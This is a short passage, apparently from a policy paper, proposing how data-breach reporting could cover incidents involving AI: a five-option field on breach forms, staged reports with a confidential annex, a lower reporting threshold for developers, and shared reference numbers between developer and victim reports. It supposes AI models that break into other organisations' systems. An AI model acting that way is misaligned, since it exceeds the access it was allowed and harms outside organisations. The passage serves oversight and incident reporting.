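No single option covers both incidents, so the most promising approach combines three: a five-option field on every breach form, a staged report with a confidential annex when an AI system acted or produced the leaked output, and a lower reporting threshold for developers whose models break into other organisations. The developer and the victim could put the same reference number on their reports, so that an official who received a report of an unexplained intrusion from one could find the explanation in the other's report.
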